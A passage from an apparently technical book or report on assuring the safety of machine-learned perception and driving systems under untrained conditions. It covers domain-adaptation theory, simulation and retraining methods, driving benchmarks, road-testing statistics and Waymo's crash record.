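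*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a related result for inputs that never appear in the training source. Two environments can produce the same training data but require different answers on new inputs. Suppose two construction sites look identical in clear air, but in dust a dim upright shape is a worker at one site and a wrapped pallet at the other. The same training procedure, given the same clear-air images, produces the same detector for both sites, so its answer to the dim shape is wrong at one of them.

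Unlabelled dusty images can help, but only to a limited extent. One common method gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues found pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart using the training data, where this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

Another method trains a network to produce internal features that look alike in both domains, in the hope that a decision rule learned from clear images will also work on dusty ones. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the classifier still fails on the target domain. For example, a network could match the features of workers in dusty images to those of pallets in clear ones. The two sets of features would look alike overall, but the classifier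 would label the workers as pallets.

Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that unlabelled target examples reduce the number of labelled examples an algorithm needs in some settings. But even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, and that set is enormous for camera images.

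In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) concludes that generalizing to data unlike the training data is an unsolvable problem without assumptions about the task. He says these assumptions must be weak enough to hold in practice but strong enough to improve performance. Some are sound for one task and completely false for another, so success with one kind of shift is little reason to expect success with another.

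Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also require that an expert in the field be able to judge whether the assumption holds, which matters a great deal for a safety case. A site engineer can say whether workers look the same on Saturdays, but would struggle to say whether λ is below 2% for a class of neural networks.

### Fifty networks with the same score

These theorems describe what could go wrong in the worst case. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested experimentally whether ordinary training leaves a model's behaviour in new conditions undetermined. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

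D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the weights, and had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test. The researchers then ran stress tests, including one on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur or reduced contrast, and another on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies' accuracy diverged on these tests, though how much depended on the type of stress. The accuracy of 30 copies of BiT, a larger network trained on many more images, also diverged.

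The team got a similar result when it trained several models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random choices. The models performed about equally well on images from camera types in the training data, but performance varied more from model to model on images from a camera type that training had not included.

The 50 networks shared their data, architecture and training procedure, so the differences in how well they handled damaged images came from random choices. The standard test barely revealed these differences. This is good evidence that ordinary training only partly constrains how a network responds to new conditions.

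The networks' shared training must have constrained them to some extent, however, because they did not behave arbitrarily on the stress tests. The spread in their results is also a poor measure of their error, because even if all 50 had agreed in dust, they could all have been wrong in the same way.

Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's generalisation error into three parts, and the third helps to locate the problem. The Bayes error is what no classifier could avoid, for example because people disagree about the right label. The approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture. The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best possible network with the same architecture. Some setting of the weights may find people in both clear air and dust, but training on clear images gives the developers no reliable way to pick it out from the many others that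 do equally well in clear air.

Retraining a component may change how it performs in untrained conditions. Langford's measurements in simulated dust, for example, apply to the particular detector he tested. If he retrained it on the same images with a different random seed, it would probably score about the same on clear images, but he would have to repeat the dust tests to know whether those results had changed.

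### Constraints from outside the training data

D'Amour and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the application to supply what the training data leave out. Engineers can sometimes build that knowledge into the component. For example, darkening an image uniformly doesn't change whether it shows a person, so they can divide each pixel's brightness by the image's average brightness before passing the image to the detector. An image at half the brightness then produces the same numbers as the original, so the detector must give the same answer, even if the training data contained no dark images.

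This proof covers an untrained condition without needing test results from it, but it assumes that brightness falls uniformly. A real construction site at dusk has lamps, long shadows and camera noise, which don't fit that assumption. The mathematics is certain, but somebody still has to show that it describes the real change.

Engineers can also put a hard limit on what a component's output can do. If a learned controller sets the robot's speed, a separate limiter can hold it to 1 metre per second whatever speed the network outputs. With brakes that slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, it then stops within 25 centimetres once braking begins. Limiting outputs helps less with the detector, because its most dangerous output, "no person here", is also a normal one. The speed limiter reduces the harm that missing a person can cause, but it doesn't make a miss less likely.

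Other parts of the system can also limit the collision rate. In the earlier case, one input in ten thousand comes from untrained conditions. If the detector misses everyone in those conditions, the collision rate could be as high as 101 per million. If the ultrasonic range finder then stops the robot in time in 99 cases out of 100, that maximum falls to about 2 per million. This equals the best row in the table, although nobody has learned anything new about the detector. The argument therefore restricts claims about the component much more than claims about the whole robot.

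However, the evidence about the range finder must come from the same difficult conditions. Relying on a figure of 99 in 100 from tests in clear air would repeat the original mistake with a different sensor. Dust might affect ultrasound less than a camera, but the engineers would have to check that.

Such protection can make a system less useful. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, a monitor so strict that it issues a warning about every input. The network is then safe, because the system never acts on its output without a warning, but it is also useless. A robot that stops whenever its camera image is slightly unusual would rarely hit anyone, but it might not finish many patrols.

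Some constraints also cover more unanticipated conditions than others. Correcting for brightness handles one change that an engineer had to anticipate. The speed limit does not depend on the camera image, so it applies in every condition that leaves the limiter and the brakes working, including ones that no engineer has imagined, but it will not stop the robot from rolling slowly into an open trench.

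## Can wider training, simulation or larger models close the gap?

If the construction-site detector has never been trained on dusty images, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. Its developers can photograph dusty scenes, add artificial dust to their existing photographs, or generate dusty scenes in a simulator. They can also start from a much larger model already trained on a very wide range of other images, some of which presumably contained dust.

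### Searching for the raindrops that matter

In 2021 Langford and his supervisor Betty Cheng introduced Enki, a tool for conditions that developers can simulate but have no real examples of. Its main test case is a raindrop on the camera lens. Langford represents the condition as a function

x′ = T(g, x)

where x is a clear image, g is a list of settings, and x′ is the same image with a raindrop added. The settings are the drop's horizontal and vertical position, its radius and its blur. Langford calls each list of settings a context. One context might be a slightly blurred drop in the centre of the image, with a radius a tenth of the image's size.

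Nobody can test every context, so Enki searches for a useful selection by imitating evolution. It starts with ten random contexts and applies each one to a sample of the training images. It then runs the network on the altered images and records how the network behaves. The record includes an F-score for each class of object, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the network finds). It also includes which of the network's neurons were active. Together these numbers form a vector p, and the context's novelty score is

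novelty(p) = (1/k) Σ ‖p − pᵢ‖

The sum runs over the k most similar vectors in an archive of earlier contexts, and Langford set k to 3. A high score means the drop affected the network differently from any drop in the archive, even if the drops look alike. Enki keeps the 50 most novel contexts, combines the settings of high-scoring ones, changes some values slightly at random, and repeats this for 50 generations.

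The archive contains both harmless and harmful drops, which helps developers see what distinguishes them. In one run, large drops near the centre of the image had the most varied effects.

Langford reset the network's weights and retrained it on the original photographs. In each pass he altered about half of them, using contexts picked at random from the archive.

He tried this on two networks. One classified the tiny single-object photographs in CIFAR-10, a public dataset, and got 91% of the unaltered test images right. The other was his KITTI street-scene detector. The table compares Enki with a simpler method that picks contexts at random. The middle columns show how many percentage points lower each original network scored on Enki's test images than on the random ones. The last two columns show how much more robust a network became after retraining with Enki's contexts than after retraining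 with random ones.

| Condition | CIFAR-10 accuracy, points lower | KITTI recall, points lower | CIFAR-10 robustness gain | KITTI robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 3.1 | 1.68 | 0.65 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 7.2 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| All three | 37.9 | 4.9 | 0.45 | 1.51 |

Random contexts were mostly easy, so a developer who relied on them would have badly overestimated how well the CIFAR-10 network copes with changes in brightness. Enki's test images were also harder than those from DeepTest, an earlier tool that looks for images that activate as many neurons as possible. In the brightness and contrast tests, harder images tended to activate fewer neurons, so DeepTest's search for high activation led away from them. A score on Enki's images doesn't measure how often the network would fail in service, because the archive ignores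 how often each kind of raindrop occurs.

The robustness figures measure how stable the network's predictions are, not whether they are correct. For each image, Langford used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much each context changed the predictions, then took the inverse of the largest change. A network that is equally wrong with and without the raindrop therefore gets a high score.

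The KITTI retraining results also rest on little data. Langford states that he ran at least ten trials of each experiment, but his published values for KITTI retraining imply only 2 to 5 pairs. This follows from the formula for a paired t-statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. The raindrop figures also suggest that random retraining made the detector less robust, since Enki's advantage was 2.38 over the randomly retrained network and 1.19 over the original.

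Langford's later work on his rover shows more clearly how much retraining helps. The rover's detector had an F-score of 96.8% on ordinary images of people and deer. This fell to 2% when he varied the colour and lightness at random, and to 5% when he added random raindrops. He then used Enki to train a separate network for each condition, which raised the scores to 60.7% for lighting and 87% for raindrops. The lighting network still performed far worse than the original did in normal light.

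The same function simulated all the raindrops in these experiments, for both training and testing. They were round and stationary, whereas real drops can run down the lens and bend light into the picture from outside the camera's view. Langford assumed that the difference was small enough to ignore. He suggests checking the results by placing real droplets on a lens with the positions and sizes that Enki identified.

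### Synthetic images tested against real ones

Data augmentation means altering existing training images. In *Filling the Gaps*, Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024) tested it on real photographs of a condition missing from the training data. Their detector detects people on the ground so that a drone can choose a safe place for an emergency landing. They trained it on 1,154 photographs taken from below 70 metres and tested it on 588 taken from between 70 and 103 metres. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed people and false detections, was 0.56 at the lower altitudes and 0.27 at the higher ones.

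The team then added three kinds of synthetic high-altitude image to the training set. The first, made by shrinking real photographs and piecing them together, raised the score at high altitude to 0.44. The team made the second by pasting cut-out people onto other aerial photographs, and the third by rendering scenes in a game engine. Small numbers of these images helped slightly, but larger numbers made no difference or lowered the score.

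The ranking changed when the team trained detectors only on synthetic images and tested them on 60 photographs from a different collection. Pasted people produced the highest score, game-engine images scored slightly lower, and shrunken photographs scored about half as high as pasted people. Rüter and colleagues think the shrunken photographs did well at first because the real training and test images all showed the same grassy park. The team needed real photographs from the missing altitudes to find out which kind of synthetic image would help.

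Altitude is also easy to imitate, since a person seen from higher up looks much like the same person made smaller. Dust is harder because it hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters lamplight.

### Randomised and generated worlds

One problem with game-engine images is that a network can learn quirks of the graphics that do not exist outdoors. Domain randomisation tries to prevent this by varying the graphics widely instead of making them more realistic. In each training step, the program draws a list of simulator settings ξ at random, such as surface textures, lamp positions and camera angles. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average loss over all the settings it might draw:

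minimise E_ξ[L(θ, ξ)]

If workers appear in every colour and under every kind of light, the detector cannot rely on orange vests or on the simulator's usual shadows. Ideally, a real construction site will then look like one more variation. But this protects only against differences that the settings cover, so they would have to include dust. Langford's results suggest that random settings may also produce mostly easy scenes, so the difficult ones have little influence on the average loss.

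Generative simulators reduce the work of building each condition by hand. Langford describes an early example, DeepRoad, which uses a neural network to turn photographs of clear roads into snowy ones but must learn from a large collection of real snowy photographs. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that can work from a written request. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Further training enabled it to produce both camera images and readings for lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

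In simulation, Waymo's engineers can change the weather or time of day with a sentence, rearrange the road and its traffic, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different action. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings tend to fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the recordings don't include the view from there. Waymo claims that its model stays realistic in such cases because it can generate the missing views. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

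Other developers keep a conventional simulator and make its output more realistic. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) mentions Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer as an example.

Waymo's demonstrations, which include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac, show that its simulator can produce a wide variety of scenes. However, the announcement contains no measurements of whether the driving software reacts to these scenes as it would to real ones. Being able to simulate a condition also doesn't mean that the software can handle it. Waymo published its simulated flood in February 2026, and in April floodwater swept away one of its cars in San Antonio. Waymo may not have trained that car's software on such scenes, or the training may not have taught the software to stop.

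### When a simulated result counts on the road

Suppose developers have matched pairs of scenes, each consisting of a real scene and its simulated copy. Every real failure either also happens in the simulator or doesn't, so

P(fails on the road) ≤ P(fails in the simulator) + P(fails on the road but passes in the simulator)

The first term on the right is easy to measure. To measure the second, developers must record real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator, and run the same version of the component on both. If the detector fails in 1% of simulated dusty scenes, and in 5 of 1,000 matched pairs it fails only on the real image, its estimated failure rate in real dust is at most 1.5%, before any allowance for sampling error. Without matched pairs, the second term is unknown, however realistic the simulated dust looks to a person.

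The pairs have to come from the condition in the safety claim, since a simulator that reproduces rain accurately may still get dust wrong. Developers also need to keep these pairs separate from the recordings used to build or tune the simulator. If the claim is about a whole vehicle, the comparison has to include how the vehicle moves, because a small steering error changes every image that follows. A simulator can estimate how often the detector fails in dust, but only observations of real sites can establish how often dust occurs.

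Simulation is most attractive for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to record, but matched pairs of simulated and real data are hardest to get for those same conditions. Engineers can sometimes check part of the simulation, for instance by comparing simulated and real lidar readings from a tank of muddy water. That comparison would not be enough to show how a moving car behaves in a flood.

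A failure in simulation is useful even if the simulator has not been validated. Engineers can try to reproduce the failure on a test track, and if it is real, they have found a fault they might otherwise have missed. A pass in an unvalidated simulator gives them nothing comparable to check. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore use simulation to compare driving models and find their weaknesses, and do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

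### Do broadly trained models already cope?

Some newer driving systems start from models trained on text and images from much of the internet. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, can describe or reason about the scene in words, and outputs a path or driving commands. Such a model may recognize a hay bale even if no driving dataset contains one, so its earlier training may have covered a condition that is missing from the driving data.

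High scores on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, are weak evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar conditions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, cites a leading score of 85.94 for one such model, SimLingo, and concludes that language brings clear benefits. But *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that models encounter Bench2Drive's test environments during training.

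*Fail2Drive* tests those conditions directly in the driving simulator CARLA. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share the same location, road layout and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single aspect of it. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales might block both lanes. Models could not be trained on the 17 new kinds of situation, but they could have any amount of general pretraining. The team ran each model with three random seeds and measured the share of routes it completed successfully.

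| Driving model | Main input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion (includes a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo (vision-language model) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
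| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average drop was 22.8%. Orion's drop was the smallest, which gives the objection some support. But Orion still succeeded on fewer of the changed routes than SimLingo, whose drop was nearly three times as large. So broad pretraining did not reliably protect these two models. They also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

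PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so better perception alone would not have solved its problem. In one case, TransFuser++ recognised a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. On routes where a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. A rule-based driver with access to the same hidden simulator data as PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, but the researchers had written rules for the new situations. Its score shows that the routes were passable, but provides little evidence of how rule-based drivers handle situations their rules don't cover.

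*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports results more favourable to language-based models. It tests how well models plan a path from corrupted camera and lidar data in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. One measure tracks how much the corruption increases collisions, and values near 100% indicate that a model copes well. The language-based models stayed between 100% and 200%, while models without language reached up to 907.69% in extreme weather. The models without language kept closer to the recorded paths but did worse on collisions.

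However, the language-based models were more easily disrupted by corrupted text instructions, which was a new weakness. According to *Lost in Fog* (2026), the benchmark covers six kinds of sensor corruption and five kinds of prompt corruption. Because the drives are recordings, a model's chosen path does not affect the camera images it receives next, so the test cannot show whether the model would recover from a bad decision.

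The most striking evidence for the objection is *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), in which four general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park. Each model received camera images and set the steering and speed directly, and the car could keep moving while the model generated its next command. Each model had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway. Two of the four models improved considerably between attempts, with their earlier attempts kept in context.

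A general-purpose model completed the course, which is good evidence that broad training can carry over to an unfamiliar task. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because there was only one success in at most twelve attempts, the speed was low, and there was no matched familiar course for comparison. Ramabadran and colleagues also found that the wording of the task and the format of the tool's output affected whether the models drove or refused.

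Broad pretraining also makes it harder to know which conditions the training missed. Gerstenecker and colleagues let models use any general pretraining partly because tracing everything in it would be impractical. Developers of a small detector can search their 6,000 images for dust, but developers who build on an internet-scale model may be unable to tell whether its training data included a flooded underpass, or whether those examples were labelled correctly.

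More tests are under way. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes the robustness of language-based driving systems under real-world disturbances as largely unexplored. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines how glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens affect a model's accuracy and whether its confidence matches that accuracy. However, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system fails safely under distribution shift, because information can be lost or altered between sensing, reasoning and physical action.

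### What more training cannot supply

Each of these remedies can improve performance in conditions that someone can describe. Enki needs a function that produces the condition, while a generative simulator may need only a sentence describing it. Enki can also find harmful combinations of conditions that developers had considered only separately, and a generative model could produce scenes no engineer asked for. But developers have no measure of how many other conditions these methods still miss.

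In the earlier example, familiar inputs caused about 1 failure per million. Untrained inputs made up one in ten thousand and could cause up to 100 more failures per million. Suppose half of those untrained inputs involve dust, and well-validated tests after retraining show that the component fails on at most 1% of them. Dust then adds at most 0.5 failures per million. The other half can still add up to 50, so the upper limit is about 51.5 per million, and perfect performance in dust would lower it only to 51.

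A model that handled all 17 new situations in *Fail2Drive* would deserve more confidence, but nobody could calculate from its score how often it would fail in conditions that the researchers had not imagined. The situations in a test like this are ones that researchers thought of, not a random sample of the surprises that cars meet on the road.

More training also cannot restore information that the camera never captured. If thick dust makes the image the same with or without a worker behind it, any detector that uses only that image will be wrong in one of the two cases. Langford advises leaving images out of the training set if a simulated raindrop completely hides the object. Training could teach the detector to report that it can't see, but the robot would need another sensor or another viewpoint to find the worker.

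## How much can testing and road experience establish?

A car on public roads meets conditions about as often as they occur, including conditions that no researcher thought to simulate. If a fleet drives far enough without causing harm, its developers can estimate an upper limit on the combined risk from familiar and untrained conditions without listing either. The distance they need depends mainly on how rare the harm has to be.

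### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability r of causing a death in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. Its probability of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, developers choose n so that a car with rate r would cover the distance without a death only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

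n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are at least as safe as the average. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

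The 95% is the minimum chance that a car worse than the limit fails the test. The probability that a car that passed is as safe as the average driver may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

The distances are manageable for modest targets. If one failure per 1,000 miles were acceptable for the construction-site robot, about 3,000 failure-free miles would be enough. But the limit for commercial aircraft, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

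Engineers call such targets ultra-high reliability. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot demonstrate them, and that adding backup software does not solve the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But even a very slight tendency to fail together would make joint failures much more frequent, and detecting that tendency would take about as much testing as demonstrating the original target.

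Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of s more failure-free hours is t / (t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours.

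### Evidence from before the test

Developers usually have some evidence about a car's safety before it goes on the road, such as verification of its emergency-stop system or millions of simulated miles. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. However, few people can justify a complete prior. An assessor who chooses one for convenience adds unsupported assumptions, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions when the test produces no failures.

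*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor states only the probability θ that the car's fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor for that rate, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence after the test.

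If nobody dies in the test, the worst case has a simple form. It puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that meets the goal. It puts the remaining probability just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Solving for the distance that gives confidence c yields

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

In the worked example, the engineering goal is a car 100 times safer than the average human driver. The claim is that the car is at least as safe as the average driver, with 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the distances for 10% and 90% prior confidence, and the 50% and 95% rows follow from the formula.

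| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| None stated (RAND's method) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal gives odds of 9 to 1, and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. The 69 million miles roughly double the odds, and the rest of the confidence depends on evidence from before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that earlier confidence on a simple safety subsystem without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means. As with the robot's range finder, this evidence also has to hold in conditions missing from training. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in lower rates.

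A death during the test reverses the advantage of starting with confidence in the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate the distance needed to support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. An assessor who treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles, while one who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets its goal needs 3.88 billion. With 43 deaths and a limit of 0.872, the distances are 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion miles. The second assessor's starting belief allows for a nearly perfect car, which would almost never kill anyone, so under this method, a death counts as strong evidence that the car missed its goal.

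The same comparison includes classical figures of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles. These look much better, but they are for testing an easier claim, that the car beats the human average of 1.09.

### Kinds of event that nobody has met

These calculations put a limit on the total failure rate, but they don't show how much of it comes from conditions the fleet has never met. Developers usually improve a system by driving it and fixing the surprises they find. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this works only if surprises repeat. If there are a great many kinds, each extremely rare, the distribution has a heavy tail, and fixing the ones that have occurred barely lowers the rate of new ones.

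Two hypothetical fleets each encounter a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Fleet A's surprises come in 50 kinds, each occurring once in 50 million miles. Fleet B's come in 50,000 kinds, each occurring once in 50 billion miles. After 500 million miles, both have recorded about 500 surprises. Fleet A has encountered every kind about ten times, and if its engineers have fixed them all, few or none remain. Fleet B has encountered only about 1% of its kinds, and fixing those lowers its rate from 1 surprise per million miles to 0.99.

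Developers can tell which situation they are in by counting how many kinds have occurred exactly once. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on wartime work by Alan Turing. If a log contains n events and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

share of the next events that will be of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

We can see why by taking each event out of the log in turn and checking whether another of its kind remains. None remains for the N₁ events whose kind appears only once, so those events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁ / n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the average probability of meeting a new kind after n − 1 events.

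Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds appear only once. The estimated share of future unusual events that will be of a new kind is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%, which is about one in 200. If the company's cars log an unusual event every 1,000 miles, they will meet a new kind about every 200,000 miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would at first meet a new kind nearly three times a day. For fleet B, where almost every kind of unusual event in the log appears once, the estimate is about 99%.

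This estimate gives developers some evidence about e, the share of inputs that come from untrained conditions, which they would otherwise have to guess. But it covers only events that a person or program recognised as unusual, and a car that drives into a closed lane without noticing the closure may log nothing. It also depends on how finely people sort the log, since a hen and an elephant on the road could count as one kind of event or two. And it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

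Once developers have identified a condition, they can count encounters with it. To show with 95% confidence that a car handles at least 99% of such encounters, they need 299 independent encounters without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A large fleet could encounter 299 rainy evenings quickly but might take many years to encounter 299 deep floods.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. They add about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

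The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes that the car does not change and that no deaths occur, and RAND's benchmark covers every kind of road in the country. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in them.

For more common outcomes, Waymo takes human crash rates from police records. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. With that correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82% fewer. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

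The table compares Waymo's injury crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
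| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

About 3 crashes caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. The count could be low by chance, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 9 crashes, would be 85% fewer.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers fund, checked the comparison by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of automated-vehicle incidents in federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, instead of correcting the human figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.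 Waymo supplied the mileage, but the two methods handle unreported crashes so differently that their agreement is good evidence that Waymo's crash rate really is lower.

The evidence in the IIHS study also quickly becomes sparse when researchers divide it into smaller categories. The study found only three crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high. In Austin, two crashes put Waymo slightly above the human rate. The study found no deaths, but average drivers in those areas would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

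Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics object to the human benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. This answers the objection about old cars but not the one about distraction. Teoh and colleagues defend the human average as a useful baseline but add that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe".

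Infobae also reports Koopman's criticism that aggregate safety figures can understate edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This criticism applies to Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes, which this comparison omits because it excludes freeways. Even on surface streets, such an incident would affect the injury rate only if somebody was hurt.

The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these streets, and it includes whatever untrained conditions arose there. It is weaker evidence about kinds of accident that have not happened yet. If a kind of accident has never occurred in 271.3 million miles, the 3 / r formula gives an upper bound on its rate of about one in 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet could still have about two such accidents a year.

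Waymo has also looked for evidence about fatal crashes that doesn't depend on mileage. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many deaths from human error. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

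### When the road or the car changes

The mileage formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which requires that neither the operational profile nor the car changes. Moving to a new city changes how often the car meets each condition, and a software update changes how the car responds.

Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports, but its safety comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets appreciable snow. El Español reports that Waymo plans to reach Toronto in 2028, and the 271 million miles give no direct evidence about driving in a Canadian winter. Even within a city, the total can overrepresent some seasons because the fleet is growing. Nearly a fifth of the mileage came from the second quarter of 2026.

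Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to such changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in city A. Given the 90% prior confidence described earlier, that is enough to claim that the car is at least as safe there as the average driver. The assessor wants to make the same claim for city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, the car needs no additional miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in B. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in A.

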